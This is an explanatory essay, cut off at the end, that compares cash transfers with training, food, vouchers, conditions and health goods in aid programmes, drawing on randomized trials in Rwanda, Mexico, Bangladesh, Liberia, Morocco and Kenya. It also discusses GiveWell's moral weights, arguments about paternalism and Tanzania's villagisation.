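*Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2022) reports results from 18 months after the trial began. The training programme gave out no money or equipment, but it added about three hours of productive work a week to a base of 18, more than doubled productive assets, and raised savings. Trainees scored half a standard deviation higher on a test of business knowledge. However, training did not clearly raise income or consumption. Cash roughly doubled monthly income, quadrupled productive assets, and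 raised household consumption by 20 to 36%. Neither training nor cash clearly changed the share of people with a job.

At equal cost, cash did better than training on income, productive assets, livestock, personal consumption and life satisfaction, and worse only on business knowledge. Training moved some people into paid jobs outside farming, while cash moved people out of farm labour, which paid about 10 cents an hour, and into their own businesses.

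This comparison is less reliable than the one for Gikuriro. Training cost much less than forecast, at $332 per person offered a place, while even the smallest transfer cost the donor $395. The equal-cost result is therefore an extrapolation to a transfer smaller than any the trial tested. However, the $332 excludes the value of the trainees' time, and they reported spending 23 hours a week in class.

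The advantage of cash also depended on how much people already had, since the first few hundred dollars made a large difference and the next few hundred made little. Giving someone training on top of $410 cost the donor almost exactly as much as giving $750 and appears to have been the better use of the money, although the two groups differed clearly only in business knowledge. People who got $750 also worked fewer hours than those who got $410.

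*Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2022) found that most of the gap between cash and training had closed three and a half years after treatment. Both groups had kept about half of their earlier gains. At equal cost, the only detectable difference was a marginal lead for training in business knowledge. About a third of the businesses started with the cash were no longer operating, while training had led to fewer new businesses but more durable ones. Rwanda had gone through three strict Covid lockdowns between the surveys, and people in the comparison group had lost 63% of the value of their productive assets, so it is hard to know how long the gains from either programme would have lasted in ordinary years. Neither produced a lasting escape from poverty. The finding that cash beat training applies only to the first year and a half, although being richer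 for that long is worth something in itself.

### Food parcels in Mexican villages

Both Rwandan programmes mainly provided teaching, while Mexico's food support programme, PAL (Programa de Apoyo Alimentario), provided food that the government had chosen. Every month, the government trucked parcels of about ten foods, including corn flour, beans, rice, oil and fortified powdered milk, to poor households in remote villages. As it introduced the programme, it randomly assigned about 200 villages to receive parcels, cash or nothing. The help was worth about 12% of a household's previous consumption, in a population that lived on less than $2 per person a day.

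Cunha (2012), in *Testing Paternalism*, used this experiment to test whether the parcels changed diets as the government intended. A parcel can change a family's diet more than cash would only if it contains more of a food than the family would have bought with the money, and the family eats some of the extra. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a parcel contains 2 kg of powdered milk, and that families consume 0.5 kg if given cash and 1.7 kg if given the parcel. The parcel supplies 1.5 kg more than they would have chosen, but they store, sell or give away 0.3 kg, so it adds 1.2 kg to their diet.

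The parcels raised total food consumption by about as much as the cash did, after Cunha adjusted for the parcels being worth more. This is because every household would have consumed more food than its parcel contained even without the parcel. The result in these villages matches the small-parcel case in the first section's budget example.

The parcels did change how much families ate of some foods. Families already ate plenty of beans, so the beans in the parcel mostly replaced ones they would have bought. But the parcel contained far more powdered milk than families with cash chose to buy. People who received a lot of one food also cut back on similar foods, which offset part of the effect. Children in parcel villages took in somewhat more iron and zinc, probably from the fortified milk, but after a year there was no meaningful difference in height, weight, anaemia or sickness between them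 and children whose families got cash.

Families given cash spent most of it on nutritious food such as fruit and vegetables, and very little on alcohol, tobacco or junk food. The food parcels cost at least 18% more to administer than cash. A year may be too short for extra iron and zinc to affect children's height, but anaemia, which affected 18% of children at the start, should respond faster. On this evidence, the government spent more to override family choices that were already reasonable.

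There was still a good argument for the parcels that didn't depend on how well families choose. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, found that the foods in the parcels became about 4% cheaper in the villages that received them, while cash barely changed prices. The likely cause was the extra supply from the deliveries. The difference lasted until the end of the data, up to 22 months after the programme started.

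The effect on people's budgets was small in better-connected villages and larger in poor, remote ones, which had few competing shops and little outside trade. In the remote villages, cash raised overall food prices by about 1.5%, and the foods included in the parcels were 5% cheaper under parcels than under cash. Choosing parcels over cash there gave consumers an extra benefit, through lower prices, worth about 14% of the transfer. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the benefit came partly at the expense of local people who grew or sold food.

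This helps explain the mixed evidence on cash and prices in the previous section. Cunha and colleagues point out that Mexico's main cash programme, which hardly affected prices, ran in more developed villages than PAL did. An agency choosing between cash and food might therefore learn more from checking how many shops a village has and how easy it is to reach than from asking whether people will spend the money wisely.

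### When food or vouchers did better

PAL's parcels did no better than cash at raising food consumption overall, but food aid sometimes changes diets more than cash does. In northern Ecuador, the UN's World Food Programme gave poor Ecuadorians and Colombian refugees $40 a month for six months as cash, food or supermarket vouchers. Melissa Hidrobo, John Hoddinott and colleagues compared the three in a randomized trial, published in 2014 as *Cash, Food, or Vouchers?* All three improved diets. Food raised calorie intake the most, and vouchers increased dietary variety the most.

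The likely reason is what each kind of help provided. The food was mostly rice, lentils and oil, which are dense in calories. The vouchers bought only foods from a list the agency had drawn up with nutrition in mind. Families could spend cash on anything, so not all of it went on food. Whether food or vouchers did better than cash depends on whether the goal is more calories, a more varied diet or whatever the family most needed that month. Food also cost several times as much to distribute as cash or vouchers, so it was the most expensive way to achieve any of these. In a wider set of trials, McIntosh and Zeitlin see a fairly consistent pattern in which food adds more calories and cash adds more variety.

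Indonesia had a more basic problem, which was that aid often didn't reach the people it was meant for. For years, the government delivered rice to villages for poor households, but local leaders often shared it much more widely, so each poor family got only part of its ration. The government then switched to electronic vouchers for rice and eggs, and randomized the timing of the change across 105 districts. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues studied the switch in *Food vs. Food Stamps* and found that eligible households in voucher districts received 46% more aid, because the vouchers went directly to named families. Among the poorest 15% of households, poverty fell by about a fifth. People also got better rice and ate more eggs.

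Vouchers gave families a little more choice, since they could pick their shop and decide between rice and eggs. But most of the gain came from families actually receiving what the government had promised them. The study had no cash group, so it can't show whether letting families buy other things would have helped or hurt. It does show that much of a transfer's value can be lost before it reaches families, so comparing cash with goods by the value that left the warehouse overrates the goods.

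### Why people restrict others' choices

The programmes in Rwanda and Mexico rested on the belief that families would do better with training or powdered milk than with money. McIntosh and Zeitlin argue that a donor who spends money on outcomes recipients would not choose should have a clear reason why recipients would fail to choose what is best for them. Do people who restrict others' choices usually have such a reason?

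In a laboratory experiment published in 2021 as *What Motivates Paternalism?*, the economists Sandro Ambuehl, B. Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels let some participants decide which options others could choose from. The choosers could take less money sooner or wait for more. The participants setting the options often removed the earlier payment, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that this made the choosers better off.

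Participants who removed other people's options acted as if they wanted others to live up to the standard they set for themselves. They did not tend to remove the options they wished they could resist themselves, which suggests they were not drawing on useful experience of giving in to the same temptation and regretting it. They also removed impatient options when every payment lay well in the future, so the pull of immediate money could not have been the problem. Those who intervened in the laboratory were more likely to support real policies that restrict choice.

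The experiments suggest that a giver's sincerity and confidence are poor evidence of being right, because people can feel sure they are helping someone while mostly applying their own ideals. Saving is a common ideal, and a programme designer who admires thrift might well set up savings groups paying 5% in villages where people owe money at 22% or more, and feel certain that this was for the villagers' good. But the experiments don't show that givers are usually wrong. They involved decisions about patience and modest sums of money, and a nutritionist with blood tests showing that 18% of children are anaemic has far more evidence than a stranger in a laboratory.

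## Cash combined with advice in Bangladesh and Liberia

A helper can also give people money and try to influence how they use it. The sister from the first section, who worries that her unemployed brother is eating badly, could give him $50 and tell him which cheap foods are healthy (informing). She could write "for food" on the envelope (labelling). She could help him write a shopping list and stick it on his fridge (planning). Or she could pay him only in weeks when he goes to a cooking class (conditioning).

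He loses the money only if he skips the class. He can ignore the advice, the envelope and the list, but they put different pressures on him. Advice adds to what he knows and can leave his aims unchanged. The envelope shows him what she wants, and he may not like to disappoint her. The list is his own, but she can hold him to it later. Researchers have tested all four methods in randomized trials, though real programmes often mix them.

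### Two years of nutrition training in Bangladesh

The Rwandan nutrition programme Gikuriro mostly taught families and gave them almost nothing to spend. A programme in rural Bangladesh combined teaching with a regular income. From May 2012 to April 2014, the UN's World Food Programme gave monthly aid to poor mothers who had a child under two at the start. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) designed the programme and evaluated it in two trials of 250 villages each. One was in the northwest, which was poorer but had better markets. The other was on the southern coast, where bad weather was a bigger threat and markets were harder to reach. Each trial divided its villages by lottery into five groups of 50, with about ten households taking part in each village.

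| Group | What each mother received | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1,500 taka (about $19) a month | Both |
| Food | 30 kg of rice, 2 kg of lentils and 2 litres of fortified oil a month | Both |
| Mixed | Half the cash and half the food | Both |
| Cash with training | The full cash payment and nutrition training | Northwest |
| Food with training | The full food ration and nutrition training | South |
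| Comparison | Only a basic mobile phone, which every group got | Both |

The food was worth the same as the cash when the programme began. *Transfers, Nutrition Programming, and Economic Well-being* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2019) describes the training. Every week a local woman trained as a nutrition worker led a one-hour session for 9 to 15 mothers on feeding young children, vitamins and minerals, hygiene and health care, using songs, role play and demonstrations. One session a month was for mothers only. The nutrition worker invited husbands and mothers-in-law to the others, because they help decide what a family buys and how it feeds its children. She also visited each home twice a month, and staff met village heads, religious leaders and teachers to win their support. Mothers attended 48 or 49 of the 52 sessions a year. Attendance was a condition of the aid, but a mother who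 missed a session got a home visit, and nobody lost her payments.

Cash with training raised children's height for their age by 0.25 standard deviations, a little under a centimetre for a three-year-old, and cut stunting by 7.8 percentage points, according to Ahmed, Hoddinott and Roy (2024), in *Food transfers, cash transfers, behavior change communication and child nutrition*. No other kind of aid, including food with training, measurably changed children's growth.

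This is a large effect. In Rwanda, a cash transfer of $532 raised children's height by 0.09 standard deviations, and the Bangladeshi mothers received only about $450 over two years. But providing training as well as cash cost more than providing cash alone, and no group received the cost of the training as extra cash. The trial therefore shows that training added something, but not whether a larger payment would have added as much.

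### Why cash and food gave different results

Ahmed and colleagues could check what mothers had learned, what households earned and what they ate. The Communication Initiative's *Food Transfers, Cash Transfers, Behavior Change Communication and Child Nutrition*, a summary of the paper, reports that scores on questions about feeding young children rose by 19.4 percentage points among mothers in the northwest who got cash and training. Mothers in the south who got food and training learned about as much. Cash wasn't enough by itself, and knowledge can't have been either, since only the first of these two groups had children who grew better.

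Better diets are the most likely reason that cash with training helped children grow. Nearly every kind of aid increased the calories households obtained, but cash with training increased them most and added the most animal-source foods, such as meat, eggs and milk. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that food alone failed because it didn't lead children to eat more of what they needed to grow. A mother given rice may know that her toddler needs eggs but still need money to buy them. This explanation is incomplete, though, because a family that gets free rice can usually buy eggs with some of the money it would have spent on rice.

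The two training groups also lived in different regions, which weakens the comparison between them. The lottery assigned families to groups within each region, but families in the south already had worse access to markets, and that may be why food with training did less. The comparison within the northwest, where cash with training did better than cash alone, is more reliable. No group got training without aid, because another large trial was already testing that.

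Ahmed and colleagues found that households with training also consumed more and built up more assets than households that got the same aid without it. The content of the training doesn't explain this, since it didn't cover running a business or managing money, and it discussed vegetable gardens and poultry as a way to feed a child. Ahmed and colleagues think the meetings themselves may have helped, apart from the information taught, by giving women more contacts and more say at home, which made it easier to start earning. Researchers who visited saw women arrive early and stay late to talk.

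*Sustainable poverty reduction through social assistance* finds that four years after the aid stopped, households that had received cash with training still consumed more and were less likely to be poor. Food with training had a similar but weaker effect, cash alone had lasting effects only in some settings, and food alone had none. Information can also spread at no extra cost. *Behavior change communication activities improve infant and young child nutrition knowledge* reports better knowledge and practice among neighbours who weren't in the programme. The government was persuaded early, and IFPRI's *Improving social safety nets* (2016) describes its decision to add nutrition training to the country's largest programme for destitute rural women from January 2017.

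The training formally left mothers free to feed their children as they liked. But a weekly session, a fortnightly visit and a mother-in-law who had heard the same advice put a lot of pressure on them. A mother who disagreed may have found it hard to say so.

*Can transfers and behavior change communication reduce intimate partner violence* found that women who had received training with either cash or food were also suffering less violence from their partners four years later. Transfers alone had no such lasting effect. IFPRI's *Cash transfers with behavior change communication reduce intimate partner violence* (2023) offers the explanation that poverty and customs of seclusion had isolated these women and lowered their status, which probably exposed them to violence, and that regular group meetings helped to change this.

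### A joint spending plan in Liberia

There was good reason to expect planning to reduce violence too. Many fights between spouses in poor households are about money, so couples who agree on a plan and keep to it might fight less, and a wife who helps write the plan might gain more control over spending. GiveDirectly describes a pilot with 80 Kenyan households that tested planning tools with this in mind.

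The full test took place in rural Liberia, with more than 2,300 households in two counties. *Better Together?* (Gupta, Leight and colleagues, 2026) compared communities where couples received cash, communities where they received the same cash and made a joint financial plan, and communities that received neither. NPR reported on the study in September 2026 in *Needy couples got cash and a spending plan*. Couples who were given cash received $750 per household in four instalments from 2022, split equally between the partners. Liberia's usual programme pays about $250 a year, normally to the woman, and many men had complained of feeling excluded.

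The planning took about 45 minutes. A staff member asked the couple what they wanted to do with the money, and they put their four main priorities on a poster that showed a happy family. Those who couldn't write used stickers, such as a picture of a stack of books for education. They could hang the poster at home. One couple agreed on education, food and home repairs. The wife paid their five children's school fees, bought rice and paid off debt, while the husband bought solar light bulbs and cement for the leaking roof.

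Compared with cash alone, adding a 45-minute planning conversation led couples to invest more of the money productively and improved their economic outcomes by 0.16 standard deviations. But it also increased violence between partners among the couples most at risk of conflict before the programme. NPR reports that the increase occurred only among those who had made a plan. The researchers had decided in advance to compare couples by their earlier levels of conflict, so they didn't find this result by trying one subgroup after another.

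Cash itself is unlikely to be the cause. Buller, Peterman and colleagues reviewed 14 quantitative studies of cash transfers and partner violence. Violence decreased in 11, and effects were mixed or harmful in only two. In a separate trial in Liberia, Aggarwal, Aker and colleagues found that one-time cash transfers reduced partner violence.

Sarika Gupta, who co-led the study, and Amber Peterman of UNICEF, who wasn't involved in it, both suspect that conflict started when one partner broke the plan and the other objected. Gupta also suggests that planning may have shifted power towards women, and that some men responded with violence. The study hasn't shown which of these happened. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Bangladesh, where women's greater bargaining power seems to be one reason violence fell. The results may have differed because the Bangladeshi women met other women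 every week for two years, while the Liberian couples just took home a poster. The Bangladeshi husbands may therefore have had more to lose if other people heard about any violence.

The plan was not binding, and the couple could still spend the money on anything, but each partner now had less freedom to change their mind without an argument. This matters when judging help that "leaves the choice to the recipient", because the recipient here was two people, one of whom might be afraid of the other. An average gain of 0.16 standard deviations doesn't make up for that. A programme could ask each partner privately about past violence and leave out the joint plan where there has been some, but nobody has yet tested whether this would prevent the harm. The researchers hope to repeat the study with changes.

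People who plan alone don't run the same risk, though they may not gain much either. In *Great Expectations*, Adhvaryu, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) studied 2,170 patients of an HIV organisation in Uganda. Some received $135, about two months' household income, with no guidance. Others got the same sum after two compulsory sessions in which they discussed temptation and requests from relatives and wrote a non-binding spending plan. A third group was only told that the money would come in a year, and even they worked and spent more than people who expected nothing. Both groups that had received the cash gained about twice as much as the third group. Planning doesn't seem to have made much difference, which suggests that most of these people could already decide what to do with $135.

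### A label and a condition in Morocco

In 2008 Morocco's Ministry of Education wanted more rural children to finish primary school, and planned to pay parents whose children attended. Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues persuaded it to also test a version without the condition, and reported the results in *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (2015). The programme, Tayssir, paid about $8 to $13 a month per child. The average household had about two children signed up and received roughly 5% of its consumption. A lottery covering about 320 rural school areas decided whether families received labelled money without the condition, money with the condition, or none, and whether the father or the mother collected it.

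With conditional money, a child who missed school more than four times in a month lost that month's payment. With labelled money, parents got paid whether or not the child attended, but they had to sign up at the school with the headmaster, and the flyer showed pupils at their desks and the words "So that your child's seat is not left empty".

These are the results after two years where fathers collected the money, adjusted for differences between the groups at the start:

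| Outcome | No money | Labelled | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6–15 attending school | 73.7% | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| Pupils in grades 1–4 who dropped out | 10.0% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Earlier dropouts back in school | 14.7% | 26.8% | 21.0% |

A larger set of school records showed no difference in dropout between the two kinds of payment. Labelled payments brought more children back to school, especially girls. Paying mothers made little difference. Benhassine and colleagues calculate that an extra year of schooling cost about $89 in labelled payments and $10 in administration.

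The trial had no group that received plain cash, so it can't show how much of this was due to the label. In the pooled results from Crosta and colleagues, labelled programmes did no better than others on enrolment, and an earlier study of a child benefit in Slovenia found no effect of the benefit's label on spending. But Tayssir's label was unusually strong, because headmasters normally enrolled a child in school while signing the family up for the money. Parents who did nothing further therefore had a child on the register.

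The label also raised parents' opinion of the returns to education and of their local school, although the payments had improved neither. Benhassine and colleagues think parents took the programme as a sign that education matters. If parents had underrated schooling before, the label made their beliefs more accurate; otherwise, it persuaded them without informing them. The children's maths scores didn't clearly improve.

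The trial was a poor test of conditions, because most parents didn't know about them. In both groups, about half the parents thought after a year that payment depended on attendance, and few thought so after two years. Enrolled pupils missed only about one day a month, so few families lost a payment and learned of the condition that way. The condition may still have done some harm, if headmasters were reluctant to sign up children they expected to miss school.

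Conditions can work when people understand them. Benhassine and colleagues cite a Brazilian programme where attendance rose after families were warned, and again when they began to lose money. In Colombia, by one estimate, children would have had 86% fewer preventive health visits without a condition. A trial in Burkina Faso found no significant overall difference between conditional and unconditional cash, though the condition seemed to help girls, and children who were out of school.

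In Malawi, conditional cash kept more adolescent girls in school, but unconditional cash did more to prevent teenage pregnancy and marriage. Girls who dropped out under the conditional programme lost their payments, and they married and had children sooner than similar girls who received unconditional cash.

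## Where the giver's choice does better: clean water and bed nets

Cheap ways of preventing disease make the best case for giving people a particular thing instead of money. In rural Kenya, chlorine to make drinking water safe for a family of five costs about $0.30 a month, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Chlorine Dispensers for Safe Water*. Yet fewer than 10% of households used chlorine in the part of Kenya where the randomized trials reported in *Social Engineering* took place.

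### Chlorine at the well

The economist Michael Kremer and his colleagues spent several years trying to raise that figure. Information and marketing did little. When the researchers delivered free chlorine to people's homes, more than half of households used it. They also put free dispensers where people collect water. The MIT economist Esther Duflo describes one of these trials in her 2012 Tanner Lectures, *Human values and the design of the fight against poverty*. Its 20 dispensers served about 5,000 households. Of those households, 60% had chlorine in their water, compared with 8% in a comparison group.

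The dispensers changed more than the price. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Chlorine Dispensers for Safe Water in Kenya* explains that chlorine needs mixing and time to work, and that the walk home provides the mixing and some of the waiting time. The dispenser also reminds people to treat their water as they collect it, and neighbours can see who uses it.

Few trials of water treatment can show whether it saves lives, because each records only a handful of deaths. Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) therefore pooled trials in *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*. They found 53 and contacted the researchers behind each, but only 15 had usable figures on deaths, covering about 25,000 children. Water treatment cut the odds of a child dying by 30%, with a likely range of 7% to 51%. Because results varied between trials, they expect a smaller reduction, 23%, in any new study. They estimate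 that water treatment costs $28 to $72 per year of healthy life saved, which is very cheap.

The 38 missing trials are a worry because the pooled estimate is too high if researchers were more likely to record deaths when the difference looked striking. GiveWell also helped fund the study, and Kremer had helped develop the dispensers. On the other hand, the study counted actual deaths. Sharma, Waddington and Masset (2024), in *Evaluation of water treatment and child mortality*, consider this a strength because the usual method relies on carers' reports of diarrhoea and assumes that deaths follow the same pattern.

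One Kenyan trial produced a much larger figure. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021) found that four years of free chlorine cut deaths among under-fives by 1.4 percentage points, or 63%. The margin of error runs from 0.3 to 2.5 points, or from about a seventh of the deaths to more than all of them, so the trial is good evidence that free chlorine saves lives but gives only a rough idea of how many.

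### Free nets or 75 cents

Many people in aid have argued for charging a small fee for health products, on the grounds that people who pay for a net will use it and people who don't need one won't buy it. Cohen and Dupas (2008), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested this in Kenya by randomizing the price at which prenatal clinics sold insecticide-treated bed nets to pregnant women. Raising the price from nothing to $0.75 cut uptake by 75%. That was the price pregnant women in Kenya already paid at the time, for a net that cost about $6 without the subsidy.

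The fee did not reduce waste. When researchers visited some of the women at home, those with free nets were just as likely to be using them as those who had paid. The fee also did not direct nets to the women who needed them most. Cohen and Dupas tested for anaemia, a common sign of malaria, and found that the women who paid more were no more anaemic than other patients at the clinics. The fee mostly kept nets away from women who would have used them. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, this and similar studies helped persuade policymakers to reduce such fees.

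The trial had no group that received $6 in cash. But if most women turned down a $6 net at $0.75, probably few would have spent a $6 gift on one. Some may have had no money with them at the clinic, and cash would have helped those women.

### Why people pass up a good bargain

Families can hardly learn from experience that chlorine saves lives. In the trial of free chlorine, roughly 22 of every 1,000 young children died without it and about 8 with it, so almost every family would have seen its children survive with or without it. Researchers needed data on thousands of children to detect the difference.

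Malaria is also hard to recognise. When Cohen, Dupas and Simone Schaner offered rapid tests to people seeking subsidised malaria drugs at Kenyan pharmacies, only 38% of the adults had malaria. Someone who blames malaria for every fever will still get fevers while sleeping under a net, and may conclude that nets don't work. Outsiders with trial data know that nets work, which recipients have almost no way of seeing for themselves. This is an exception to Mill's view that people know their own circumstances better than outsiders do.

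The burdens, by contrast, are immediate. They are small, but small obstacles can stop people getting things they want. Duflo gives an example from Tangier, Morocco, where a utility company offered households credit to pay for a piped water connection. Researchers visited a random half of the households, explained the offer and helped with the paperwork. Of these, 69% took the credit and got connected, compared with 10% of the others. Their health didn't improve much, since their water was already clean, but they saved a lot of time and reported being happier and less tense. They were also paying for the connection, so it is hard to believe that most of the other households had simply decided against one.

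Nets also protect people who don't own one, because the insecticide kills mosquitoes that would otherwise bite them. A woman who considers only her own family will therefore undervalue a net, even if she is well informed. Giving nets away for this reason isn't paternalistic, because the aim is to prevent harm to other people. The same is true of protecting a child who had no say in whether to buy chlorine.

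### Duflo's argument from defaults

Duflo uses observations like these in an argument about freedom. In her lectures, she defines paternalism as providing for people's basic needs, usually without asking them what those needs are. She points out that rich countries do this for nearly everyone. Clean water comes out of the tap, many vaccinations are compulsory, and employers choose a pension plan and often a health insurer. People in rich countries who make no decisions will mostly be fine, while poor people who do nothing will drink dirty water and leave their children unvaccinated. In her view, someone rich in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would have more trouble avoiding vaccination than someone poor in Mali would have getting it.

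By a simple count of options, that might make the person in Mali freer. Duflo rejects this measure and uses Sen's idea of capability instead. Health and security are basic capabilities, and people are more likely to have them when they don't depend on making the right decision every day. She argues that cholera makes people in Haiti less free even if they could avoid it by treating their water. She also thinks that when you take care of people's basic needs, "you give freedom, not take it away" (quoted in the Harvard Gazette, 2012), because constant decisions about those needs drain people and leave less room for other choices.

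The point about other choices is more convincing. Time and attention are means, much like money, and the Tangier households clearly gained time. But Duflo also says that a person is freer in a city that chlorinates the water even if their options are the same as elsewhere. She seems to be using "freedom" to mean a better chance of being healthy. Health is very valuable and makes many other things possible, but treating health itself as freedom makes it harder to notice when a helper has traded one for the other.

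### What the helper has to get right

A default applies a helper's mistakes to everyone who doesn't opt out, so the argument works only if the helper is right. It also matters whether the helper means well. *Randomise this on poor economics*, a review of Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee's book, on which the lectures draw, objects that they assume governments and charities have good motives and lack only knowledge. Yet Duflo herself says that many Indian villagers distrust nurses' advice partly because of the government's sterilisation campaign in the 1970s. That distrust makes even good advice less useful.

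Her lectures also describe nineteenth-century French factory owners who built hospitals, schools and homes for their workers. Some encouraged pension funds that workers would lose if they left the firm. In 1870, workers at Le Creusot went on strike for the right to form a union and manage the firm's benefits fund themselves. The owners may well have been right that workers needed hospitals and pensions, but they provided them in a way that made it costly to leave.

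People therefore need an easy way to refuse, which free nets and dispensers allow. About 40% of households near a dispenser had no chlorine in their water, and they lost nothing else by going without it. *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism* (Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) tested a scheme in which families redeemed vouchers for free chlorine. The small effort this took was meant to screen out people who wouldn't use the chlorine, but not those who couldn't pay for it. Chlorine added automatically in the pipe, another of the methods whose cost Kremer and colleagues estimated, reaches more people because it is harder to avoid.

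Humphries, in *Is Freedom Just Another Word?*, accepts that making decisions is a burden but argues that the division of labour already relieves people of many of them, without a government or charity deciding for them. A trial in India gives this some support. *The Value of Clean Water* (Burlig, Jina and Sudarshan, 2026) reports an experiment covering 60,000 rural households that offered home delivery of treated water. At low prices, more than 90% of households bought the water and kept buying it. Fewer bought it at higher prices, but a private firm could have made a profit at those prices.

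Many of the Kenyan families who didn't buy chlorine may therefore have wanted clean water but not the job of treating it. Burlig and colleagues also found that households would need more money to give up the clean water than it cost to supply. On that evidence, households value delivered clean water more than the same money in cash, so a donor's choice to deliver it may involve little paternalism.

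### GiveWell's comparison with cash

Malaria nets and cash achieve different things, so a donor choosing between them has to decide how much a child's life is worth compared with extra income. GiveWell does this with "moral weights". It assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 127 to preventing the death of a child aged one to four (GiveWell, 2025). In a very rough example from GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, $10,000 could double consumption for about 15 people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. That is about 15 units for the extra consumption against about 250 for the lives saved, though the first figure leaves out any benefit to neighbours or to health.

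GiveWell then compares every programme with a benchmark, the good done by raising the consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day. A unit of value costs about $330 at the benchmark. Until November 2025 the benchmark was GiveDirectly's main cash programme. But GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) reported that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as previously estimated, so "one times cash" no longer matched the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness.

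GiveWell revised its estimate mainly because of the Kenyan evidence on neighbours and health. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) attributes about 52% of the benefits in Rwanda to recipients' own consumption, 33% to their neighbours' consumption and only 8% to fewer child deaths. The Kenyan evidence showed that cash prevented almost half of deaths among under-fives. GiveWell halved that effect, but even the full figure would have made little difference, because cash costs a lot per household and most of it doesn't go to people at high risk of dying.

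Health programmes still do more good per dollar than cash. In 2024 GiveWell said that the programmes it funded were at least twice as cost-effective as cash, according to its new estimate for cash. Its four top charities provide bed nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and small cash payments to parents who have their babies vaccinated. GiveWell estimated that its 2025 grants averaged 16 times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness, or roughly four to five times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash.

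The gap is smaller for the least effective programmes GiveWell will fund. Since May 2026 its minimum for funding has been six times the benchmark, which is only one and a half to two times as good as cash. GiveWell heavily discounts the gains to cash recipients' neighbours. If it accepted the Kenyan results as reported, cash would score four to six times the benchmark and might reach the minimum. But health programmes may have similar effects on neighbours that GiveWell hasn't counted. GiveWell calls its figures extremely rough, and they are better evidence that nets beat cash than of the size of the difference.

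### Asking recipients to weigh lives against income

GiveWell used to base its moral weights on its staff's views. In 2019 it paid the research group IDinsight to question about 1,800 people living in poverty in Kenya and Ghana. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, which used two main methods.

In one method, people said what they would pay, in instalments over ten years, for a medicine that cut the risk of dying in that period from 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. The average for a child under five was $204. Dividing $204 by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives a value of about $41,000 for a child's life. In the other method, people chose between programmes for their community, for example one that saved six children and gave $1,000 each to five families, and one that saved five children and gave $1,000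 each to ten families. Their choices implied a value of about $91,000.

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) converted the answers into its own units:

| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey: paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choosing between programmes | 318 | 167 |

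The survey suggested that poor people value saving lives, compared with receiving money, more than donors do, and GiveWell raised its weight for a child's life to 100 before adjusting it by age. Critics of paternalism might have expected the reverse.

The survey numbers are not very reliable. Only about a third of respondents could say which risk was larger, 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000, although the researchers excluded people who showed too little understanding. In an early test, making a medicine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it, so asking about a larger risk would have produced a much lower value for a life. People may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they would choose cash over saving a child's life.

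GiveWell notes that people are generally willing to pay little for preventive medicine, which could mean that they value health much less than the survey suggests. But low spending may also reflect a lack of money and poor information about what works, and the Indian trial found that people would pay several times as much for clean water as earlier indirect estimates suggested. The true value people place on health probably lies between what their purchases and the survey answers imply, but that range is very wide. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2025) proposes comparing lives and income through people's reports of how happy and satisfied they are, which would avoid asking anyone to put a price on a life.

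In 2025 IDinsight tried several ways of getting more reliable answers, without success. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents in Kenya still refused to give up one child's life for any number of cash transfers. In 2019, 38% had refused, while 8% had always chosen the programme with more cash. A single average weight represents neither group's views. A donor who funds nets because of that average still overrules the people who would have preferred the money, even though the average came from asking people like them.

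## Imposed help that failed: resettlement in Tanzania and the PlayPump

Good evidence supported free bed nets and chlorine dispensers, and people could refuse them. In the 1970s Tanzania's government moved millions of rural people into planned villages on much weaker evidence, and after a few years it stopped letting them refuse.

### Moving a country into villages

In 1967 Tanzania had about 12 million people, nearly 95% of them in the countryside, where most lived in scattered hamlets. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to live in villages and farm together, a policy he called *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood". *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) quotes his reasons, which were mostly practical. Nyerere argued that unless people lived together, they could not use tractors or have schools, hospitals, clean water or electric power. He was right that living together made services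 easier to provide, since one clinic can serve 250 neighbouring households much more cheaply than 250 households spread across a district. Some Tanzanians had formed villages of their own in the 1960s, and *Rereading Ujamaa, rethinking freedom* (Wanga, 2025) describes how these inspired Nyerere to try to spread the practice.

At first the ruling party relied on persuasion. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials offered schools, clean water and dispensaries to people who moved. In a 1971 study, 80% of those who had moved said they mainly hoped for a higher income.

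On paper, the south-eastern region of Mtwara already had 333 of the country's 476 ujamaa villages by 1969. But in *Self-Reliance and the State*, a history based partly on interviews with elderly people there, Lal (2012) found that officials had registered some existing settlements as new villages. Other villages had as few as ten households, and people went on working their old private farms.

Accounts differ on when the government went from persuading people to move to forcing them. Carlitz and colleagues put the change at the end of 1969, when the government set 1976 as the target for completing resettlement but gave local officials no guidelines. Lal puts it in 1973. Over the next two years, members of the party's youth league and militia in Mtwara forced people who had refused to move, as well as people in the small villages, into settlements of at least 250 households. Some families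 who had agreed to move once therefore had to move again.

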